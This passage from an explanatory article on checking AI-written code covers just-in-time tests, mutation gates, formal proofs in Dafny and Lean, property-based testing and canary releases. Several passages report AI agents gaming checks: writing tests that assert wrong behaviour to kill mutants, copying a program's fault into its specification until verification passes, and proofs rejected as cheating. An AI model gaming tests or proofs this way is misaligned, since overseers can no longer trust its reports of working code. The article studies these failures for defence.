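| Hardening tests that had to kill a mutant | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Diff treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Only 2,432 of the 22,126 tests came from the two new methods. About 3.8% of those were candidate catches, roughly four times the rate for hardening tests that had to add coverage or kill a mutant, but only about twice the rate for hardening tests that just had to pass. Those plain tests produced a candidate for 3.6% of changes, nearly as many as the simpler new method. The intent-aware method produced candidates for 7.9% of changes, from about 1.3 tests per change.

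The factor of four concerns candidates, most of which are false alarms, and the study doesn't compare how many real bugs each method found. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) turned this into a claim about bugs. The researchers also asked 41 engineers whether a change in behaviour was intended, and 8 of the cases proved to be bugs. InfoQ misreports this as Meta identifying 41 issues and confirming 8 as defects. Becker and colleagues analysed the 8 bugs in detail and concluded that 4 would have caused serious failures in production.

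Eight out of 41 is 19.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. The rate for unfiltered candidates must be far lower, since the researchers asked only about the most promising ones. They asked in September and October 2025, before they ran the comparison in the table, so dividing the eight bugs by the number of tests in the table would not give a valid rate.

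Half of the bugs were serious, which is impressive given that Becker and colleagues would expect 5% to 20% of ordinary bugs to be. But Meta ran the system only on changes that a risk model had flagged, and did so overnight on spare computers. The high share is therefore due to the choice of changes at least as much as to the tests. If Meta ran the system on every change, a smaller share of the bugs it found would probably be serious, and the cost would probably be higher.

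Producing more candidates doesn't necessarily mean finding more bugs either. In a separate analysis, the intent-aware method's candidate rate was 17% for changes that reviewers accepted and about 11% for those that reviewers sent back or authors withdrew. If candidates were a good sign of bugs, the second rate should be higher, although authors also withdraw changes for many reasons other than bugs.

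Meta's study can't show how many bugs the method missed. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for a similar system, ORION, using 154 pull requests from open-source Python projects. Half of the pull requests had caused a known regression. With the better of two models, ORION flagged 49 of the 77 harmful changes, but also 34 of the 77 harmless ones. Before writing any tests, ORION lists which behaviour should change and which should stay the same. When the model wrote tests straight from the diff, it found only 26% of the regressions instead of 64%.

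Fu and colleagues then ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests in four well-known projects, which took about 15 minutes each. It gave 28 warnings, and the projects' maintainers confirmed eight previously unknown bugs. ORION warned far less often here than on the benchmark, so a team would have to try such a system on its own changes to learn how many false alarms to expect.

### When the old version is a poor guide

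In all these systems, the old version supplies the expected behaviour, and a model or a person settles disagreements. This works well when the old version is right and the change shouldn't affect its behaviour. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, gives an example from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. A pull request was meant to let a function that estimates entropy accept more kinds of array. After the change, the function returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same 14 numbers. The description gave no reason for a different result, and the developers had merged the change without noticing.

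Pradel's system, Testora, found 19 regressions this way. It also found 11 pull requests that had fixed an old bug by accident. A team that treated the old behaviour as correct would have put those bugs back.

As with a port, the comparison can't reveal a bug that both versions share, such as the shop refunding two shirts when a customer returns only one.

A change that is supposed to alter behaviour causes a less obvious problem. When the owner lowered the free-delivery threshold from 50 to 40 dollars, the agent wrote `> 40` instead of `>= 40`. A comparison of the two versions gives these results:

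| Order total | Old fee | New fee | Fee the owner wants | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No difference |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 | No difference, so the bug stays hidden |
| 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Difference, but a false alarm |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No difference |

The comparison flags correct behavior in the new code and misses the bug. A test that expects a fee of 0 at 40 dollars would reveal the bug, but it fails on both the old and new code, and Harman and colleagues label such tests "Likely Discard". A system that keeps them needs a source for the owner's rule other than the old code.

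For a new feature, such as express delivery, there may be no old behaviour, so a test of the new function won't run on the old version. ORION doesn't count such a test as evidence of a regression unless it also exposes a failure in existing behaviour. Harman and colleagues show that a test can sometimes catch a bug in new code anyway. In their example, a new function calculates the distance to a supplier and wrongly returns a negative number. A test can catch this because distances are never negative, but no such general rule determines what express delivery should cost.

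For new behaviour, some generators instead look for tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one. *ADAPT* (2026) builds such tests for pull requests. These tests respond to the change, so they are better than none, but selecting them this way assumes that the new version is correct. The agent's edited checkout test, which expects 45 dollars, would qualify because it fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

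Discarding the tests also adds a risk. Suppose the engineer asked about the 45-dollar bill says yes without checking with the owner. After the merge, the faulty code becomes the old version, and the next comparison will expect 45. A stored test that expects 50 would keep failing until someone dealt with it. Tests for a single change are therefore best used alongside a stored suite, and Meta's study doesn't test whether a team could manage without one.

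Becker and colleagues suggest keeping some of the tests. In one month their two methods generated 8,797 tests, of which 7,987 passed on the new version and could serve as hardening tests. Keeping them would bring back some of the maintenance that Meta wanted to avoid, and somebody would have to check their expected values.

### Mutants as a gate for new tests

A team that keeps tests needs to know that the tests can fail. The mutation score measures this for a whole suite, but a team can also use mutants to decide whether to accept a single new test.

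Meta built such a system, ACH, before its work on catching tests. An engineer describes a worry in plain words, for example that Meta's software might share messages with the wrong people. A model then writes a fault of that kind into the code, creating a mutant. If the existing tests still pass, the model writes a new test to catch the fault. ACH proposes the test only if it passes consistently on the original code and fails on the mutant.

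*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2024 trial of ACH on 10,795 classes, or units of code, in seven of the company's platforms. ACH produced 571 new tests and 9,095 mutants that the existing tests didn't catch, though many of these mutants turned out to be harmless. Engineers reviewed 191 of the new tests and accepted 73%, including many unrelated to privacy, the purpose of the trial. Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that judged new tests by coverage would have discarded almost half.

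When a coding agent changes code, CI could mutate the changed lines, run the agent's tests on the mutants, and return any mutants the tests miss as cases still to test. The *SWE Atlas* benchmark uses a cruder gate, which replaces the code under test with a stub and requires the tests to fail. Even that would remove some weak tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), about 14% of both Claude's tests and the human-written ones didn't react to a stub. Average mutation scores were 0.75 for Claude, 0.55 for Codex and 0.57 for people, so there is little reason to exempt people's tests from the gate.

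Surviving mutants can also point to code that an agent didn't need to change. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), agents' tests killed 73% of the mutants in edits that the task needed but 31% in edits that it didn't. The benchmark's hidden tests did no better on the unneeded edits.

### Cost, harmless mutants and wrong answers

The oldest objection to mutation testing is that it is slow. If a test suite takes five minutes to run, testing 1,000 mutants one after another would take 83 hours, according to *Mutation testing for the agentic era* by the security company Trail of Bits. The company's new tools, MuTON and mewt, let users run a few relevant tests first and then run the full suite only on the mutants that survive. An earlier Trail of Bits tool starts by disabling whole statements. If the tests still pass, it skips subtler changes to the same line.

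Google's tool for showing surviving mutants during code review saves more time because it mutates only the changed lines. If a pull request yields 20 mutants and the relevant tests take 30 seconds per mutant, the check takes 10 minutes. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), Google had used this method on about 760,000 changes.

Many mutants are also useless, including those equivalent to the original code. Google's developers at first judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive. Over six years, their feedback helped Google suppress unhelpful mutants, such as changes to logging, until 89% were productive.

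Language models also make useless mutants. A quarter of ACH's mutants were identical to the original code, and many others differed only in a comment, which might describe a bug that the code didn't contain. A model that checked for harmless mutants found only 47% of them. After ordinary software removed both the identical copies and the added comments, the combined check found 96%. Foster and colleagues explain that most of the remaining cases were easy to judge.

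Harmless mutants only waste computing time in ACH, since engineers never have to look at them. They are a bigger problem for a gate that requires an agent to kill every mutant. The agent can't kill a harmless mutant with a legitimate test, so it may test some internal detail or alter the program until the mutant makes a difference. The gate needs a way to excuse harmless mutants, and the agent that wrote the tests shouldn't decide which ones to excuse.

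A test can also kill a mutant by asserting the wrong behaviour, as the agent's first discount test did. A gate can even lead an agent to write such a test. Suppose the mutation tool changes the agent's faulty `> 40` to `>= 40`, which happens to be what the owner wanted. The existing tests pass on both versions, so the mutant survives. To kill it, the agent adds a test:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_40():
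    assert delivery_fee(40) == 5
```

The mutation score goes up, but the suite will now fail if someone fixes the bug. ACH carries the same risk because its prompt describes the current code as correct. At Meta, an engineer reviews each test before it enters the suite and may notice the mistake. Trail of Bits warns about this risk with a similar example, in which a program acts on `priority >= 2` and an agent has to decide whether a priority of exactly 2 should count. The company wants agents to stop and ask in such cases, and says it is still working on this.

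The surviving mutant is useful even though the agent can't safely kill it alone. It shows that the two versions of the rule differ only when the order total is 40 dollars, a case that the comparison with the old program missed. The agent can ask the owner whether a customer should pay for delivery on an order of exactly 40 dollars. Once the owner says no, the agent can correct the code and write a test that expects 0.

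## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

The agent in that example asked about an order of exactly 40 dollars only because a mutant revealed that case. A formal specification gives the rule for every total, in a notation that a computer can analyze. If somebody proves that the code follows the rule, nobody has to choose totals to test. Agents became good at writing such proofs in 2026, but they are less reliable at writing the specifications.

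### How a proof covers every input

This is the delivery fee in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method DeliveryFee(total: int) returns (fee: int)
  requires total >= 0
  ensures total >= 40 ==> fee == 0
  ensures total < 40 ==> fee == 5
{
  if total >= 40 { return 0; }
  return 5;
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true before the method runs. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must be true when it finishes, and `==>` means "implies". The verifier treats the total as an unknown and follows each path through the code without running it. If the total is at least 40, the fee is 0; otherwise, the fee is 5. Both results satisfy the postconditions, and every total follows one of these two paths, so checking both paths covers every total.

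If an agent writes `total > 40`, an order of exactly 40 dollars takes the second path and gets a fee of 5, but the postcondition requires 0. The verifier reports an error even if nobody thought to test that total. The guarantee covers only inputs that the precondition allows, so it doesn't apply to a negative total.

Loops need more work because the number of rounds depends on the input. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. It repeatedly moves the last digit of the input to the end of the result:

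| Rounds completed | Digits left | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | none | 321 |

In every row, adding the remaining digits to the result in reverse order gives 321. A statement that stays true on every round is called a loop invariant. The proof establishes that the invariant is true at the start and that each round keeps it true. So when no digits remain, the result must be right, however long the number was. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and completed the proof in about two minutes.

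That proof is in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of a finished proof. Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus instead pass the conditions to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds invariants and hints until the solver succeeds.

Even a machine-checked proof shows that software is correct only if several conditions outside the proof hold. The specification must describe what people want, the checker must not accept false proofs, and the compiler must produce a program that behaves as the source code does. The network, the disks and any unverified code must also behave as the proof assumes.

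### Judging the specification of a sort

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  return [];
}
```

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a useless program that can be proved to meet its specification. The specification has a postcondition that compares every pair of positions in the output. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no pairs to compare, so it meets the specification and a verifier would be right to accept it.

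The repair is a second postcondition, `multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. A multiset records how many times each value occurs. If the author wrote only that both lists must contain the same values, the program could drop duplicates. The table compares possible outputs for the input 20, 5, 20:

| Output | In order | Same values | Rearrangement |
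|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | yes | no | no |
| 5, 20 | yes | yes | no |
| 20, 5, 20 | no | yes | yes |
| 5, 20, 20 | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last output is both in order and a rearrangement of the input. For any list of numbers, exactly one output meets both conditions. A person who has checked these conditions doesn't need to read the sorting code, which may be long and intricate. They judge a specification instead of reading code, much as they do with acceptance tests, which specify behavior informally through examples.

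This job takes some imagination, because the reader has to think of bad programs that would satisfy the conditions. The repaired specification would still accept a program that takes a year to sort a thousand numbers. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports five cases in which an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The replacements were correct, and the specifications did not require speed.

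### The case that AI makes proofs affordable

Proof used to be too expensive for nearly all software, because bugs would have cost most companies less. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

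Kleppmann argues that AI changes this calculation because language models can write proofs. It doesn't matter if they invent nonsense, since the checker rejects it and the agent tries again. He would rather have an agent prove its code correct than have people review it, and he expects programmers eventually to ignore the code as they ignore a compiler's output. His claim goes further than Turnbull's similar comparison for tests, because a proof covers inputs that nobody listed.

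de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, makes the same case more forcefully. Leonardo de Moura created Lean and has an interest in its success. The essay describes how Claude, with little human guidance, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. The proof covered inputs of less than a gigabyte. In mathematics, Claude has written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits mentions in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) and which would have been far too expensive to write by hand.

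The zlib theorem has the same weakness as the first sorting specification. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing test suite, which rules this out. De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is true only if the specification excludes useless programs.

For complicated software, de Moura suggests using a slow, simple program as the specification. People check the simple version, and an agent writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same answer. This avoids much of the unfamiliar notation, though people still have to get the simple version right.

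### The case against

Most software has no agreed specification to verify it against. The shop's owner hadn't decided whether a return on day 30 counts until somebody had to write a test for it. In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (evakhoury, 2025), a Hacker News discussion of Kleppmann's post, one programmer listed everyday problems that a proof wouldn't solve, including confusing screens, outside services that change, and customers who aren't sure what they want. Another commenter objected that fewer people can read a formal specification than can write the code. Kleppmann accepts that defining the right properties will become the hard part, but expects this to be much quicker than writing proofs by hand.

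Requirements also change. When the owner lowers the free-delivery threshold, somebody has to edit two lines of the specification, and the verifier can recheck the short method at once. Ye and colleagues point out that in a large program, changing one piece of code can break proofs in many other files. Agents might be able to repair those proofs with little effort, but Ye and colleagues leave that question to future work.

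A team can avoid some of these problems by specifying only part of a program. At a 2026 conference, Varun Pant, who leads verification teams at Amazon Web Services (AWS), advised starting with critical code and one concrete property that people can explain (summarised in AI Engineer, 2026). For the shop, that property could be that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid. Most changes to prices, discounts and delivery would not require changing that rule.

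The objection that bears most on AI-written code is that agents may write the specification too. De Moura argues that a proof forces hidden assumptions into the open, where a wrong one will make the proof fail. It often will, but not if the same assumption is in both the specification and the code. The agent that misread the discount rule could have written:

```dafny
ensures due == basket - discount + Fee(basket)
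```

The code calculates exactly this, so the proof would succeed despite the misreading.

### How well agents write proofs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but these scores are already out of date.

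*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark of about 1,000 programming-contest problems in Rust. Given the specification and the code, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote a valid Verus proof on its first attempt for 13.8% of the problems. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to write Lean proofs for all the problems.

Three other studies from 2026 used different tasks. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues had a model repeatedly repair its work in response to errors the verifier reported. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* tested agents on 100 proof tasks from existing verification projects. Ye and colleagues asked agents to write all the code in repositories adapted from real projects and prove it correct.

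| Source | What the agent or model had to write | Language | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Proof only, one attempt | Verus | 13.8% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Proof only, up to 40 official checks | Lean | 1,007 of 1,007 problems |
| Breen and colleagues | Missing parts of proofs | Dafny | 725 of 782 tasks |
| *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT* | Proof only | Lean | 93 to 100 of 100 tasks |
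| Ye and colleagues | Code and proof for a whole repository | Lean | 27 of 43 repositories |

Much of the jump from 13.8% to 100% seems to come from letting the agent see errors and try again. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the Verus version of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The known proofs are public, so the model may have seen some in training, but nobody had published Lean proofs of these problems. The Lean proofs cost a median of $1.20 each, and the whole run cost $1,792. Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier, but Lean's kernel checked every proof.

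Whole repositories were harder. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 repositories within the 90-minute limit. Most of the remaining specifications depended on facts about several parts of a program, and the agent had to discover and prove those facts first. Newer models may do better.

In four of these five studies, people had written or carefully reviewed the specifications, and the agents could not change them. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' software, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

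### Whether the specifications are faithful

Given the problem descriptions in VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but an adequate specification for only 57.2%. It produced a specification, code and a valid proof together for 6.8%.

Experts also make mistakes in specifications. Xie and colleagues reviewed their reference specifications by hand, then tested most of them on deliberately wrong outputs. They found 60 that accepted wrong answers. For example, one problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is missing, but its specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

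This check is mutation testing applied to a specification, and it takes little effort. A team could give the sorting specification the input 20, 5, 20 with an empty output and see that the specification accepts it. Ordinary tests can also expose a weak specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some postconditions that the code provably satisfied but that were too weak to support the tests' assertions.

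A high verification rate can be weak evidence that programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 method that writes Python programs by way of Dafny. On a set of short tasks, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved, for instance, that these programs would finish, but nothing general about whether their answers were right. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed a strict set of tests, so at least 355 of the accepted programs failed.

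The model was imitating an example in its prompt that had no postcondition, so the result doesn't show that the model couldn't write one. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or translating Dafny into Rust, but wrong specifications are a likely cause.

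In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether faulty code misleads a model. They gave three models a written requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. Those programs should fail verification against a faithful specification, but each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of them.

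Most of the other specifications did not lead to a false pass. Many contained errors that stopped the verifier from reading them, and others failed for unrelated reasons. The verifier accepted 33 of the wrong programs with GPT-5.5's specifications and 83 with GPT-5.4-mini's. In most of these cases the specification had copied the program's fault.

The formula for the chance that a passing change is wrong applies here too, again with 20% of programs wrong before the check:

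| Model | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed | Chance that a passing program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 13.6% |

Passing verification with GPT-5.5's specifications is fairly good evidence that a program is correct, but three quarters of the correct programs didn't pass. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, and newer models would probably verify more programs.

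One of the correct programs shows why a team shouldn't keep a specification just because it passes verification. The requirement defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, and the program computes the number of cells with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied this formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it at once. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. An agent that keeps revising until verification succeeds may therefore replace a faithful specification with a copy of the code. On wrong programs, GPT-5.5 wrote the most faithful specifications after one round of repair, and further rounds reduced the number of faithful ones.

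Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, looks for specifications that do not match the original request by translating them back into English. One model, which does not see the request, describes what the specification guarantees, and another compares this description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of a list, but the first model described a result containing everything except the last element, which exposed the mistake in the specification.

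On textbook Dafny programs, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the unfaithful specifications and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones. If 20% of specifications were unfaithful, about 1.5% of the specifications it accepted would be unfaithful. The researchers made the unfaithful examples by damaging correct pairs, so an agent's own misreadings may be harder to spot. Separating the two steps helped weaker judges much more than the strongest one. But the English description also lets the shop's owner check the specification, as Lyons proposes for tests.

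### Where verified systems failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree with one another, for example about the contents of a database. The researchers found 16 bugs:

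| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disks | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The last row is impressive, because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement and the researchers found many protocol bugs in comparable unverified systems. The other bugs occurred where a proof relied on assumptions about the real world. To demonstrate the fault in the specification, the researchers changed seven lines so that the server no longer ignored repeated requests, which in a shop could mean refunding a customer twice. The changed program still passed verification. The system's developers replied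 that they had known about the gap and had intended a narrower guarantee. The researchers then built testing tools that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

AI-written verified code has since shown the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the Lean version of zlib in April 2026, in which a Claude agent ran the program on more than 105 million altered inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the code generated from Lean, but a 156-byte file could crash the archive unpacker, which nobody had verified. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

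Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's release notes (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as a theorem, even a false one. A separately written checker did not have this bug but had recently had a different one, and an attacker could have exploited both in one proof. Running two checkers therefore helps, but a false theorem can still pass both.

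Trail of Bits found a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. If a program asked for a piece of text at an enormous position, the logic returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole original. Trail of Bits combined the two answers to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Such a contradiction can be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. This works only in proofs that assume the compiler is correct, and Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof. Serbanuta and colleagues rejected every proof that relied on more than Lean's three standard axioms. A team should do the same with agents' proofs, because agents try shortcuts. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the grader had rejected the best agent's proof as cheating for about 14% of the specifications that agent failed to complete.

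### Cedar, a proved model with tested code

AWS uses formal proof in Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Its engineers write a simpler version of each main component in Lean, about a tenth of the size according to the Lean project, and prove that this model has the important properties. They then test the production code, which is written in Rust and not directly proved correct, by running it and the model on random rules and requests and comparing the answers. They make about 100 million comparisons a night, according to AI Engineer's summary.

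The Lean model serves as an oracle for the Rust code, much as the old Zig version did for Bun, except that AWS has proved properties of the model. The proof covers every input to the model, but AWS still relies on tests to show that the code customers use matches it. According to slides from luxas.dev, the process found at least 21 bugs and missed 9, and AWS releases a new version only when the tests pass.

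*Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by the testing company Antithesis, describes the same gap in other software. Starting from a formal model prevents many bugs, but programmers, human or AI, can still make mistakes when they turn the model into production code.

### Property-based testing

Some parts of Cedar have no Lean model, and AWS checks them with property-based tests. The programmer states a general property instead of working out an expected answer for each input, and a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the property. SoS-VO's *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* describes one of Cedar's properties, which is that printing a rule as text and reading it back must give the same rule.

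The shop could test its refunds this way with Hypothesis, a Python library:

```python
@given(prices=lists(integers(1, 100), min_size=1, max_size=5),
       discount=integers(0, 100))
def test_refunds_never_exceed_payment(prices, discount):
    assume(discount <= sum(prices))
    shop = new_shop()
    order = shop.buy(goods=prices, discount=discount)
    shop.deliver(order, date(2026, 3, 1))
    for item in range(len(prices)):
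        shop.return_item(order, item, date(2026, 3, 10))
    assert shop.total_refunded(order) <= sum(prices) - discount
```

The `@given` lines make Hypothesis generate orders of one to five items with random prices and discounts. The `assume` line skips orders whose discount is larger than their price. The test then returns the items one at a time and checks that the refunds never add up to more than the customer paid for the goods.

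The refund function that passed both of the owner's acceptance tests would fail this one almost immediately, because it refunds the whole order each time a customer returns an item. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler failure, such as two 1-dollar items with no discount, for which the shop refunds 4 dollars instead of 2. The owner did not have to think of partial returns as a special case, but the programmer did have to make the test generate them, because a test that always returned the whole order at once would have missed the fault.

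A property, like a specification, can be too weak. A shop that never refunds anything would pass this test. The owner's acceptance test rules that out because it requires a refund of 30 dollars on day 30, so the team needs both tests.

Generated inputs are still only a sample. If a tool picks order totals evenly from 0 to 999, a hundred tries have about a 10% chance of including exactly 40 dollars, the only total where `>` and `>=` differ. The programmer can set the tool to generate more totals near the threshold, while a proof covers that total without this adjustment. But a property-based test runs on ordinary Python code and doesn't require a special language or a proof. If a missed case would do serious harm, the team can later have an agent try to prove the same property.

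## Canary releases, production monitoring and runtime checks

A property-based test generates only the kinds of order that a programmer specified. Once the shop's new checkout code is live, customers place orders that nobody thought of. A team can learn from those orders without exposing every customer to a fault if it releases the code gradually, compares it with the old version and can roll it back quickly.

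### What only real use reveals

Test environments never match the live system exactly, as Google's *Canarying Releases* points out, so some defects get through however careful the testing. Prisma, which hosts programs that run on Bun, found one such defect. To save money, it pauses a customer's program when nobody is using it and resumes it when a request arrives. The program's database connections could die during the pause, but versions of Bun from before the Rust port still counted them as open. New queries then waited indefinitely for a free connection, without an error. The Rust preview releases recovered correctly. A typical test starts the program, makes a query and finishes within seconds, so it never includes a long pause.

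Other faults appear only under a particular load. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft released in July 2026 for the servers that stand in front of Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain type of load. It was in use worldwide for more than three months before that load exposed the bug in November.

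Faults can also come from how programs interact. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) describes an eight-and-a-half-hour outage in October 2025 at Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that routes web traffic. Two versions of the control system handled a customer's valid settings, and the result triggered a dormant bug. Microsoft had no test that covered both versions at once.

### A canary release step by step

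A canary release is a partial, temporary release that helps a team decide whether to continue the rollout. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to detect gas, which affected the birds first.

Suppose the shop's engineers first send 1% of customers to a new version of the checkout, the canary, and another 1% to a freshly started copy of the old version. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* describes this arrangement, which Google and Netflix use in Kayenta, their shared tool for judging canaries. A server that has just started is often slower than one that has run for weeks, because it hasn't yet stored frequently used data in memory. Comparing two fresh servers removes that difference.

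Next, the engineers choose what to measure. Google suggests at most about a dozen measures, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good candidates. Processor use is a poor measure because it can rise without harming anybody, and engineers soon ignore a check that keeps raising false alarms. The shop should add measures of its own, such as the average bill and the share of orders with free delivery, because a checkout can respond quickly and report no error while charging the wrong amount.

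The old and new versions have to serve customers at the same time, because comparing Monday's figures for the new version with Sunday's for the old one would mix the effect of the code with the difference between a working day and a weekend. Engineers also need separate figures for each version. If the canary gets 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests, the failure rate for the whole site rises by only one percentage point, which engineers could mistake for ordinary variation.

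Kayenta's default judge comes from Netflix. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains that the judge removes extreme readings and then applies the Mann-Whitney U test to each measure. This test ranks the readings from both versions together and checks whether one version's readings tend to rank higher. The judge labels a measure "Pass" if it finds no significant difference, "High" or "Low" if it finds one, and "Nodata" if it has too few readings. The overall score is roughly the percentage of measures that pass. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95. With twelve equally weighted measures, one bad result lowers the score to 92, so the release doesn't pass.

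If the canary passes, engineers release the new version to more users. According to paddo, the web-hosting company Vercel moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, while Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. If the canary fails, the system can automatically return everyone to the old version. The payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year, and its systems automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, or 18%. Stripe hasn't said how many rollbacks were false alarms, so the figure doesn't show how many faults the checks caught. Google Cloud reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

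The volume of agents' work makes canaries harder to schedule. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time on a service, because overlapping canaries confuse the results. In *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), Riggins quotes Anthropic as merging over 30,000 code changes a day in September 2026, up from about 2,500 in May. If a company spread 30,000 daily changes evenly over 100 services and ran one-hour canaries around the clock, each canary would test about 12 changes. When one failed, someone would have to find out which of the 12 caused the failure.

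### How much traffic a canary needs

Suppose 0.1% of checkout requests fail with the old version, and the new version doubles that to 0.2%. Chance can hide such a difference, or create one where none exists. Engineers commonly accept a 5% chance of an alarm when the two versions are equally good, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of the size they care about. That 80% is the power of the test. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

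$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two failure rates. The two z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.001 \times 0.999 + 0.002 \times 0.998)}{0.001^2} \approx 23{,}500$$

The table shows how the number changes with the size of the fault. The last column is for a site that gets 100 requests a second and sends 1% of them to each group.

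| Failure rate of the new version (old version: 0.1%) | Requests in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 49 minutes |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 6.5 hours |
| 0.15% | 78,400 | 22 hours |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 19 days |

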